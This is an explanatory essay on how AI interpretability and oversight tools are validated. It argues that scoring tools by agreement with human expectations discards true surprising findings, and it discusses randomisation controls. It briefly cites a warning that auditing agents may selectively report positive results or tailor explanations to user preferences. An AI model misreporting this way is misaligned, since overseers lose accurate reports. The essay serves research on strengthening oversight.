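# Validating AI oversight tools against human expectations, and how this can filter out surprising findings

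## What oversight tools report and how they are validated

An oversight tool is any method that developers, regulators or outside auditors use to find out what an AI model does or why it does it. Examples range from a picture that marks the important parts of an X-ray to a second AI system that questions the first. Many of these tools come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Validation means testing whether a tool's reports are true and useful before anyone relies on them. The true answer about a model is rarely available, so researchers often check whether a tool's output agrees with what people already believe. This standard suits the tools poorly because they are also supposed to reveal things nobody suspected.

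*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of this kind. An engineer receives a trained image classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and that a hospital will soon use. The classifier relies on a tag that the hospital puts on its X-rays, but the engineer does not know this and has no reason to suspect it. She can ask for explanations of the classifier's decisions, and the question is whether they would help her discover that it relies on the tag.

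The engineer is invented, but the fault is realistic because classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are signals that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, lists chest drains used as a sign of a collapsed lung and scanners whose identity perfectly predicted hip fractures. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer they don't*, models trained on real knee X-rays could "predict" whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans.

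Suppose the engineer asks which parts of one X-ray affected the classifier's output. If the image has no tag, the explanation can't highlight one. If it has a tag and the explanation highlights it, she must decide whether the classifier or the explanation is at fault. If the explanation highlights the joint, she sees what she expected and will probably move on.

### The tools

The explanation in this example is an attribution map, also called a saliency map. For a given model, input and possible answer, it gives a score to each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a sentence. The simplest version uses a gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for "arthritis" on image x, then pixel i receives the size of ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the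 Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods up to mid-2026, that the result is a set of locations and does not include the computation that leads from them to the answer. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, warns that a model may focus on the correct region of a retina photograph and still use the wrong feature there.

A concept test such as TCAV measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, rather than on particular pixels. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced the model's result on one test input.

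Other tools work on a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, an activation vector, which a person cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes such a vector h and rewrites it as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h).

The encoder E turns h into feature strengths z, and the decoder D turns them back into a vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity spread over many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

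The features are initially unlabelled, so a person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second language model then receives only the label and predicts where the feature will be active in new text. The automatic interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, not that the model uses the feature for anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage of the process and the stage where the process becomes less reliable.

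Newer tools turn activity directly into text, without a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that the AI company Anthropic has used to audit its Claude models. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation vector, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The researchers report the match as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilt vector is no better than the average one and 1 if it is perfect. Their versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in that objective requires the text to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* observes that the score compares vectors rather than claims. When the model reads a passage about a historical dynasty,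 for example, the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions, an error known as confabulation.

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates a target model and writes a report on its findings. It usually starts with a question or a general instruction to look for problems. It prompts the target, reads the replies and uses them to choose its next experiment, and it may also use SAEs or other tools. Barez and colleagues warn that language models in such pipelines may selectively report positive results, or fit an explanation to what they infer the user would prefer.

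### Why ground truth is usually missing

Ground truth is what the model does or computes, known independently of the tool under test. Developers can lack it even though they have every number in the network and can record every step of its arithmetic. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that this record is as exact a program of the model's behaviour as one could hope for, but it is too detailed for anyone to understand the model from it.

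Questions about a model's behaviour are easier to answer than questions about its reasons. The engineer can find out in a minute whether the classifier changes its answer when she covers the tag, if she thinks to try it. No comparable check exists for whether a language model privately believed a conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot compare their tool's reports on this with ground truth, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post on the same kind of tool, calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" but does not call even the implausible ones false.

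The problem also occurs in small networks. Barez and colleagues describe how three teams carefully reverse-engineered networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first team worked out the algorithm that the networks had learned. The second argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. The third showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered the two. The survey leaves open whether explanations at this level have an objective ground truth.

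### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. The two are easy to confuse when there is no known correct explanation to check against.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a made-up system that highlights the words behind a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People who use it do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights show them which answers are correct, but the highlights never reflect how the model decided. A more realistic example is a text generator trained on explanations people have written. It will produce similar explanations, with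 no guarantee that the model reasoned that way. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend will take the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

In the engineer's case, a map that highlights the joint is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map highlights the tag, and this may look like a malfunction to someone who expects a classifier to examine bones.

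Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, since someone may know one fact about a model without understanding the rest, for example because they deliberately trained the model to behave that way. The argument seems right for a model that nobody has tampered with.

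Faithfulness is also hard to test directly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Barez and colleagues caution that two networks can produce the same output with different algorithms. Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to be perfectly faithful. They call for judging faithfulness by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a certain task or range of inputs.

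### Substitutes for ground truth

The easiest substitute for testing whether a tool's output is accurate is to ask whether it makes sense to people. Researchers look at the output themselves or show it to others. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) compares visual inspection to a Rorschach test that can reinforce a researcher's biases. The paper adds that a vivid picture produces a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is accurate.

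A more formal approach compares the tool's output with earlier expert findings, such as a radiologist's outline of the diseased area or a published account of how a model works. An agreement score is any measure that rates a tool by how well it matches human expectations or earlier human findings. Jacovi and Goldberg object that such reference answers reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do, whereas a tool also has to explain the model's mistakes. The radiologist's outline is ground truth about the knee but provides little information about the classifier, and it is easy to confuse the two. Barez and colleagues recommend testing automated labelling on features with known ground-truth explanations, and they suggest taking those explanations from prior human analysis.

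Researchers can use a null model to test a tool without knowing the correct explanation. A null model is a version of the model or tool with the relevant structure removed, such as a classifier with randomised weights. If the engineer's map looks the same for the trained classifier and the randomised one, it cannot show what the classifier learned. A difference between the maps shows only that the output depends on the trained model in some way.

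Researchers can also create ground truth by planting a behaviour, which means deliberately training a defect or habit into a model. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a classifier of bone age on the altered images. To confirm that the model had learned the defect, they added the tag to images it had placed in other classes and measured how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as defective if the rate was above 0.85, and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every signal they tested. The normal models are needed to measure false alarms, which are reports of a behaviour or dependence that the model does not have. Researchers test language models in a similar way with an auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The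 weakness of planting is that somebody has to think of the defect first, and it may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

The remaining substitute is intervention, which means changing something and checking whether the effect implied by the tool's report follows. Erasure changes the input. If a map correctly ranks words by their importance to the model's answer, deleting the highest-ranked words should change the answer and deleting the lowest-ranked should not. Other interventions change the model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained a description of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state partway through a couplet, which suggested a plan to end on "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often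 to "mouse" or "house". Such a test can support a claim that everyone thought unlikely. But the claim must be definite enough to predict something, and a drastic change can push the model into a state that never occurred in training, where its answer may shift for unrelated reasons.

Human judgement has kept a place in recommended practice all the same. Barez and colleagues evaluate interpretability methods on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity do not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. The fifth, human interpretability, consists of four tasks:

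- Prediction: people see explanations and predict what the model will do on new inputs. The score is P(correct | explanation) − P(correct | no explanation).
- Identification: people look for the cause of a model's error, with and without the explanation.
- Intervention: people propose repairs on the basis of the explanation, and researchers measure how many work.
- Agreement: several people write their own explanations, for instance by summarising the texts that activate a feature, and researchers measure how well these match each other and the machine's version.

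In the prediction and intervention tasks, the model's behaviour shows whether the person was right. But a good prediction score does not establish faithfulness, because Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation trick would also help people predict when a model will err. The agreement task has no independent check, and several people and a language model can share the same misreading. According to the survey, studies with people are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor.

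It also recommends that experts review a random sample of machine-written explanations, say 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged or other methods have verified. This prevents reviewers from relying on the earlier checks. But they still read what each explanation claims, so they may reject a correct one because it seems unlikely to them.

### Three senses of "surprising"

A report about a model is a surprising finding if it is true and the auditors thought it unlikely beforehand, or would have if they had considered it. The term covers three situations, which require different things from a tool.

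Auditors may consider a finding improbable. If someone had asked the engineer whether the classifier used the hospital's tag, she might have put the chance at one in fifty. The beer-drinking result is similar because it is easy to state but hard to take seriously. A tool can easily report such findings, but its user may mistake them for errors by the tool.

A finding may instead be unlisted, meaning that the auditors did not think to test for it. The engineer is in this position because the tag has not occurred to her, although she might find it quite believable if somebody mentioned it. A concept test cannot help her, since she would have to supply the concept. An attribution map needs no list, but Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners who want to confirm reliance on a visible signal to choose inputs that contain the signal, and also to choose the answer it is tied to. Practitioners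 can do this only if they already suspect the signal. SAEs and text-producing tools also start without a list, though someone still has to choose which of their many outputs to read.

Findings are hardest to report when the auditors have no concepts that can express them. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players and may have rested on a pattern that no person had thought of. People can learn some machine concepts. In chess, researchers have extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Until people learn a machine's concept, a familiar label can hide how it differs from the human one. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a unit in a language model that researchers named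 the "sentiment neuron" because its activity matched human ratings of sentiment reasonably well. They would use a new word instead, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet.

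## Why selecting for agreement can lose surprising findings

Developers usually build several versions of an oversight tool. If they choose between them by how well each version's output agrees with human expectations, they may discard the versions that report surprising findings. A more accurate tool will often get a higher agreement score, but so will a tool that repeats what people already believe. Where people are wrong, a correct answer lowers the score. Developers also adjust a tool's settings until its output scores well, and researchers publish the tools with the best scores, which other people then adopt or copy. Many rounds of tuning and copying therefore favor tools that repeat expectations, even if nobody intends it.

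### Selection without intent

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) makes an early version of this argument. It distinguishes descriptive explanations, which fit the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. People understand and trust a model better when it matches their expectations. So if users understand the model poorly, a score based on their reactions will at some point favour an explanation that matches what they already believe over a more faithful one. Later experiments on belief bias examine the effect of expectations more closely.

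Herman uses the term "implicit human cognitive bias" for traits that all users may share and that affect how well an explanation scores. Researchers who keep improving their tools on such scores will probably overfit to these traits. Publication makes this worse because only the top-scoring methods appear in print, and other researchers then imitate them without knowing which characteristics produced the high scores. Herman's paper is a position paper that states this argument conditionally and does not measure how far the process has gone.

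*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed a similar problem among employees, who have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who wants to know some number X. An employee can work to get a good estimate S, and the boss already has a rougher estimate B. If nobody will ever learn X, the boss can only reward the employee for how close S is to B, so the employee gains by finding out B. When ground truth is missing, tool developers are in the employee's position, and the auditors' expectations take the place of B. The boss can protect against this by hiding B until the employee has reported. Auditors will often find that harder, because many of their expectations are already in published papers.

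The process doesn't require anyone to aim at the score. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that research methods evolve if they vary, if the differences affect researchers' careers, and if students and colleagues copy successful methods. In the paper's mathematical model, no laboratory cheats, yet methods get worse because the laboratories that publish most pass on their habits. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The paper also collects 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Power to detect small effects averaged 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement over six decades, despite repeated complaints. This evidence is from the social and behavioural sciences. It makes the same process believable for oversight tools, which also vary and which researchers copy, but doesn't show that it has happened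 there.

Researchers have an incentive to make surprising claims, but they still have to convince people that their tool works, and the easiest way is to show that it gives the expected answers elsewhere. Smaldino and McElreath report that words such as "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 2,500% more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014. A startling claim about an AI model may well attract readers too, but the incentive to surprise favours such claims whether or not they are true.

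Leavitt and Morcos are more concerned with how individual researchers come to believe their results. They accept that intuition is essential and that an intuitive method is preferable if all else is equal, but they object that researchers leave their intuitions untested. One example is the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. In high dimensions, most of its mass lies in a thin shell at a distance from the centre, like a soap bubble, although people expect it to lie near the centre as it does in one dimension. Neural networks are also high-dimensional, so there is little reason to expect everyday intuitions to hold inside them.

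Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, ones that some possible result would refute. In their example, the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague for any experiment to refute. A better version predicts that a network will become less accurate if researchers switch off neurons that respond selectively to one feature. The best version predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be. Switching off neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that combinations of neurons matter more than single ones, and a result that would support the rival. A test like this is equally hard to pass whether the claim is expected or surprising.

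They also advise researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels. An agreement score does the opposite by giving the most intuitive results the most credit. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) extends their warning about pictures to plausibility in general, and says researchers should stop using plausibility as the sole measure of an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still describes confusing hypotheses with conclusions as commonplace in the field.

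### A score based on expert expectations

According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those people marked. This is harmless if they call the result plausibility. In *Ensemble Interpretation*, Min, Liao and colleagues (2023) use this kind of agreement to measure how well an explanation method performs.

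Min and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts whether students will pass an exam from their study time, eating habits and eyesight. Experience suggests that study time matters most and eyesight least. If a tool reports that the model gives the most weight to eyesight and the least to study time, they conclude that the tool is unreliable. However, the model might rely on eyesight, for example because short-sighted students happened to do well in the training data. Users would then have rejected the tool for correctly reporting a shortcut.

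To calculate the score, experts first rank the n features by importance, without looking at the model's explanation. The score is

L = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n,

where Iₖ is 1 if the tool and the experts put the same feature in position k, and 0 otherwise. Because only exact positions count, one surprise can ruin the score. Suppose the exam model relies mostly on eyesight and otherwise behaves as the experts expect. The correct ranking is eyesight, study time, eating habits. No feature is in the experts' position, so a tool that reports this ranking scores 0. The fully reversed ranking scores 1/3, because eating habits stay in the middle.

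Min and colleagues tried the score on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on 13 chemical measurements of wine. They explained the forest with LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour near a given input. LIME uses random samples, so its feature rankings vary between runs. Eleven runs scored between 0.38 and 0.85 against a ranking by winemaking experts. The researchers then combined the runs by giving each feature points for its position in each ranking. The combined ranking matched the experts' exactly and scored 1.0. On gas-well data with 20 features, seven explanation methods scored between 0.05 and 0.25, and their combination scored 0.9.

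Averaging reduces random variation, so the combined wine ranking may well be a better summary of LIME's output. The forest may also have learned what winemakers know. The score can't establish either point, because the experts ranked the features by their influence on wine, not on the forest. The gas-well result is harder to interpret because the seven methods disagreed widely. Several put gas content first, as the experts did, while one put it thirteenth. A match between the combined ranking and the experts' view doesn't show which methods, if any, described the model correctly.

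Min and colleagues did run one test that depended less on the experts. They trained six kinds of model, again including a random forest, on only the top-ranked features. These models performed better than models trained on features chosen by correlation, which suggests that the top-ranked features are useful for the task but leaves open whether the original forest relied on them.

Tests with expected answers also influence which tools researchers continue to develop. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two large evaluations of SAEs on concepts that researchers had specified beforehand, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Simpler methods did better, and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for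 finding concepts nobody has specified, which these evaluations did not test. Unlike in the wine example, these tests had correct answers, so if the decision was a mistake, the cause was the researchers' choice of questions.

### Two tools and 100 questions

A small calculation shows how much an agreement score can leave out. Suppose auditors answer 100 yes-or-no questions about a model, such as whether it relies on a hospital tag. They are right on 90 but don't know which 10 they got wrong. Tool A repeats their answers. Tool B examines the model and has an 88% chance of being right on each question, including those the auditors got wrong.

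Tool B agrees with the auditors when both are right or both are wrong, since each question has only two answers. If p is the auditors' accuracy and q is the tool's, the expected agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give this formula for the overlap to expect from two models with independent errors. On average, the two tools perform as follows:

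| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the auditors | 100% | 80.4% | A |
| Accuracy on all 100 questions | 90% | 88% | A |
| Surprises found, out of the auditors' ten errors | 0 | 8.8 | B |

Tool A scores much higher than tool B on agreement, although A tells the auditors nothing new. A also has higher overall accuracy, so even with complete ground truth the auditors would still prefer it if they averaged over all the questions. To see B's advantage, they would have to look separately at the ten questions they themselves got wrong.

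A perfect tool would not get the highest agreement score either, because it would contradict the auditors on all ten of their errors and score 90%. Any tool that scores higher must repeat some of those errors.

Developers can also move from B towards A gradually. Suppose they add a step that replaces B's answer with the expected one on a random half of the questions. Agreement rises to 90.2% and accuracy to 89%, while the number of surprises found falls from 8.8 to 4.4. Someone who tracked only agreement and accuracy would consider this an improvement. A real filter for implausible output, which developers might sensibly add to reduce false alarms, could have a similar effect.

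The assumption that Tool B is independent of the auditors often fails when language models do the judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The paper then used one model's answers as a substitute for the correct ones. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted errors it shared. It underrated more accurate models, which received no credit for correct answers where the judge was wrong.

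Goel and colleagues found an example of the same problem. They had a large Qwen model judge free-text answers using its own knowledge. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between judge and candidate, even after the researchers controlled for the candidate's accuracy. These experiments used exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier, but an audit that uses one language model to judge another's reports has the same structure.

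Goel and colleagues build on a measure that corrects agreement for what independent errors would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For tool A, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the observed agreement is 1, so k = 1. For tool B, the expected and observed agreement are equal, so k = 0. A high k is a sign that a tool shares the auditors' errors. But calculating k means knowing how accurate the tool and the auditors are, which requires ground truth for at least a sample of questions.

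### Why surprising reports deserve doubt and a check

One argument for agreement scores is that the auditors' expectations are right 90% of the time, so a report that contradicts them is less likely to be true. Tool B contradicts them on an average of 19.6 of the 100 questions. B is right in 8.8 of these cases. The auditors are right in the other 10.8, because B errs on 12% of the 90 questions they get right. A surprising report from B is therefore true only 45% of the time, although B is right on 88% of questions overall.

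Pauker's *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (2005) gives a rule for such cases. The odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a claim passes the test when it is true than when it is false. For tool B this ratio is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. If auditors are wrong on one question in ten, the odds that they are wrong on a particular question are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 7.3 gives a probability of 45%. If they are wrong on one in 100, the odds are 1 to 99 and the result is about 7%. The engineer who gave the hospital tag a one-in-fifty chance should raise it to only 13% after a report from tool B. John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) makes the same point about medical research, that the chance a finding is true depends partly on how likely it was before the study.

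This is a good reason to doubt surprising reports, and it rules out believing a tool whenever it contradicts people, but it doesn't justify discarding the reports. If an auditor rejects every report that contradicts expectations, only the reports that agree are left, which makes tool B equivalent to tool A.

The alternative is to check them. Suppose a separate test passes 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. Of B's 19.6 surprising reports, 7.9 true ones and 0.5 false ones pass, so a report that passes is true 94% of the time. The auditors' final answers depend heavily on which policy they follow:

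| What auditors do when B contradicts them | Final answers right, out of 100 | Surprises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Believe B every time | 88 | 8.8 |
| Keep their own answer every time | 90 | 0 |
| Believe B only if the report passes the check | 97.4 | 7.9 |

With about 20 checks, the auditors do much better than they or the tool could alone. Checking yields less when the auditors are rarely wrong. If they err on one question in 100, they must check about 13 reports to find, on average, less than one true surprise. Passing one check raises the probability that a report is a true surprise from 7% to 57%, and passing a second independent check of the same quality would raise it to 96%. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm the undiscovered behaviour could do.

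Replication serves a similar purpose in science. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how often a claim is true if at least three of ten independent studies support it. If the studies detect 80% of real effects, the claim is true 90% of the time at prior odds of 1 to 10, but less than 1% of the time at prior odds of 1 to 10,000. They assume that the studies are unbiased and that researchers report all the results. They also warn that much of what passes for replication is only indirect supporting evidence.

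Independence is just as important when auditors check a tool. If the test shares tool B's faults and passes half of the tool's false reports, 59% of the reports that pass are true, instead of 94%. Asking another expert whether the report sounds right would be worse, because an expert with the same expectations would reject both true and false surprises. The engineer would do better to cover the tag and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

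Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied surprising findings that they could check. They trained simple classifiers to separate positive from negative product reviews. These classifiers give each word a weight that anyone can read, so there was no doubt about what they had learned. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review and "fit" towards a negative one. Qu and colleagues used only words whose removal significantly reduced a classifier's performance, which confirmed that the associations were useful. The reviews explain both associations. Satisfied customers write "no more problems", and customers mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

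People who saw only the words guessed their direction correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had deliberately chosen unintuitive words, so this is weak evidence about findings in general. But a tool that reported the weights correctly would have scored poorly on agreement for these words. When people also saw examples and how often each word occurred in positive and negative reviews, they judged the words more accurately and trusted the system more.

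### When agreement is a good guide

The formula for agreement also shows when the score works. It can be rewritten as

agreement = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

If the auditors are right more than half the time and the tools' errors are independent of theirs, more accurate tools agree with the auditors more often. With auditors who are 90% accurate, a tool that is ten percentage points more accurate scores eight points higher on agreement. With auditors who are 60% accurate, it scores only two points higher, and chance variation over 100 questions would easily hide the difference. So agreement can rank tools correctly if the auditors are much better than chance and there are enough questions, but even one tool that copies the auditors' answers can make the ranking wrong.

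The auditors also have to be accurate about the model, not just its subject matter. Their expectations are more useful when they rest on evidence about the model, such as knowledge of its training data or earlier experiments on it.

Developers can more easily defend a tool's independence if they finish it before they learn the auditors' answers. Herman proposes a related separation within the tool. Developers would first produce the most faithful explanation their format allows and test it against the model, without human judges. They would then simplify it for users. For example, they might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to ten. Anyone could then measure how much the simplification reduced accuracy.

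Herman's other proposal is to write the user's expectations into the training objective, as a penalty on the difference between what the explanation predicts and what the user expects:

C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)².

The number C, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Including C makes the preference for agreement visible, and developers can set it to zero to see what the explanation would be without that preference. The remedy can still seem odd because it trains for agreement directly. Herman admits that recording users' knowledge takes a lot of work and that any bias missing from the formula would still have an effect without being noticed.

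Even under good conditions, low scores are more informative than high ones. If competent auditors agree with a tool on only half of 100 yes-or-no questions, the tool is probably guessing or broken. Agreement can therefore serve as a minimum standard. A difference between 90% and 95% means much less, since the perfect tool in the example scores 90%. The higher score may be acceptable to someone who wants to routinely confirm how a familiar system works. In an audit for unsuspected behaviour, the main reason to use a tool is to answer the questions that the auditors would get wrong, so the scoring rules need to weight those questions separately.

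## Controls with randomised models and randomised tools

A tool's output is evidence about a model only if it would probably have looked different for a different model. Suppose 90% of a tool's pictures of trained networks look convincing, and so do 88% of its pictures of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The likelihood ratio from the previous section is then 0.90/0.88, or about 1.02, so a convincing picture barely changes the odds that the tool has found something the network learned. If only 9% of the pictures of random networks looked convincing, the ratio would be 10.

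Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by looking only at pictures from trained networks. They have to run the tool on a null model and measure the second percentage. They need to know only that the random network has learned nothing, not how the trained one works. They also don't need to have expected the tool's report, so a surprising finding can pass this control as easily as an unsurprising one.

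### Saliency maps from random networks

Researchers first judged attribution maps mostly by eye. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that nobody had evaluated the main early methods quantitatively, because there was no ground truth to compare them with. New variants were meant to approximate a pixel's influence better, and they also made the maps look clearer.

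In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depended on what a network had learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they made new maps of the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

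They compared the maps in four ways. Spearman rank correlation measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The researchers calculated it with and without the sign of each score, which indicates whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. Two further measures, SSIM and HOG, compare the visual structure of the maps. The methods differed widely:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Map after randomising weights |
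|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the pixel | Changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | Changes substantially |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient averaged between a blank image and the real one, times their difference | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
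| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient with negative values removed at each layer | Almost unchanged |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backpropagation | Almost unchanged |

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the unsigned correlation, SSIM and HOG still showed a resemblance. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image or by its difference from a blank one, so the bird stays visible even if the gradient is noise.

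In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the labels no longer matched the pictures, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

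The maps that failed looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose it moves one random 3 × 3 filter w across an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ,

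where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 wherever the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore shows edges although the filter is random.

Such maps look right because the objects people expect a network to use have edges. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a person who reads highlighted edges as an explanation risks confirmation bias. For the engineer with the knee X-rays, an edge-like map would outline the bones, as she expects. It would also outline the hospital's tag whether or not the classifier used it, so seeing the tag on the map would not help her find the fault.

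### Two objections to the saliency experiments

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but object that the choice of task can affect the result of a randomisation test. For example, each picture in the standard set of handwritten digits contains only a digit. A correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may reasonably do so too. The maps are then similar even if the method responds to the model.

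They express this as a problem of confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers test it on. Their corrected measure of how much the model affects the map of image x is

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x),

where S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test included only the usual task for each image. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a correct map should differ visibly from that of a random network.

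In one task, they randomly chose half of the digit images, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to recognise which images they had altered. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on unaltered digits. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the object relevant to each network's task. Finally, they paired photographs from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a random network and a network without the extra training highlighted both.

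The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed all these tests. This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, although the evidence is example maps rather than measured similarities. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. Even so, if trained and random networks both produce a map of the digit, seeing the digit in the map is not evidence of learning, whatever the cause of the similarity. Auditors should therefore run the control on the model and images they are investigating rather than rely on a method's general reputation.

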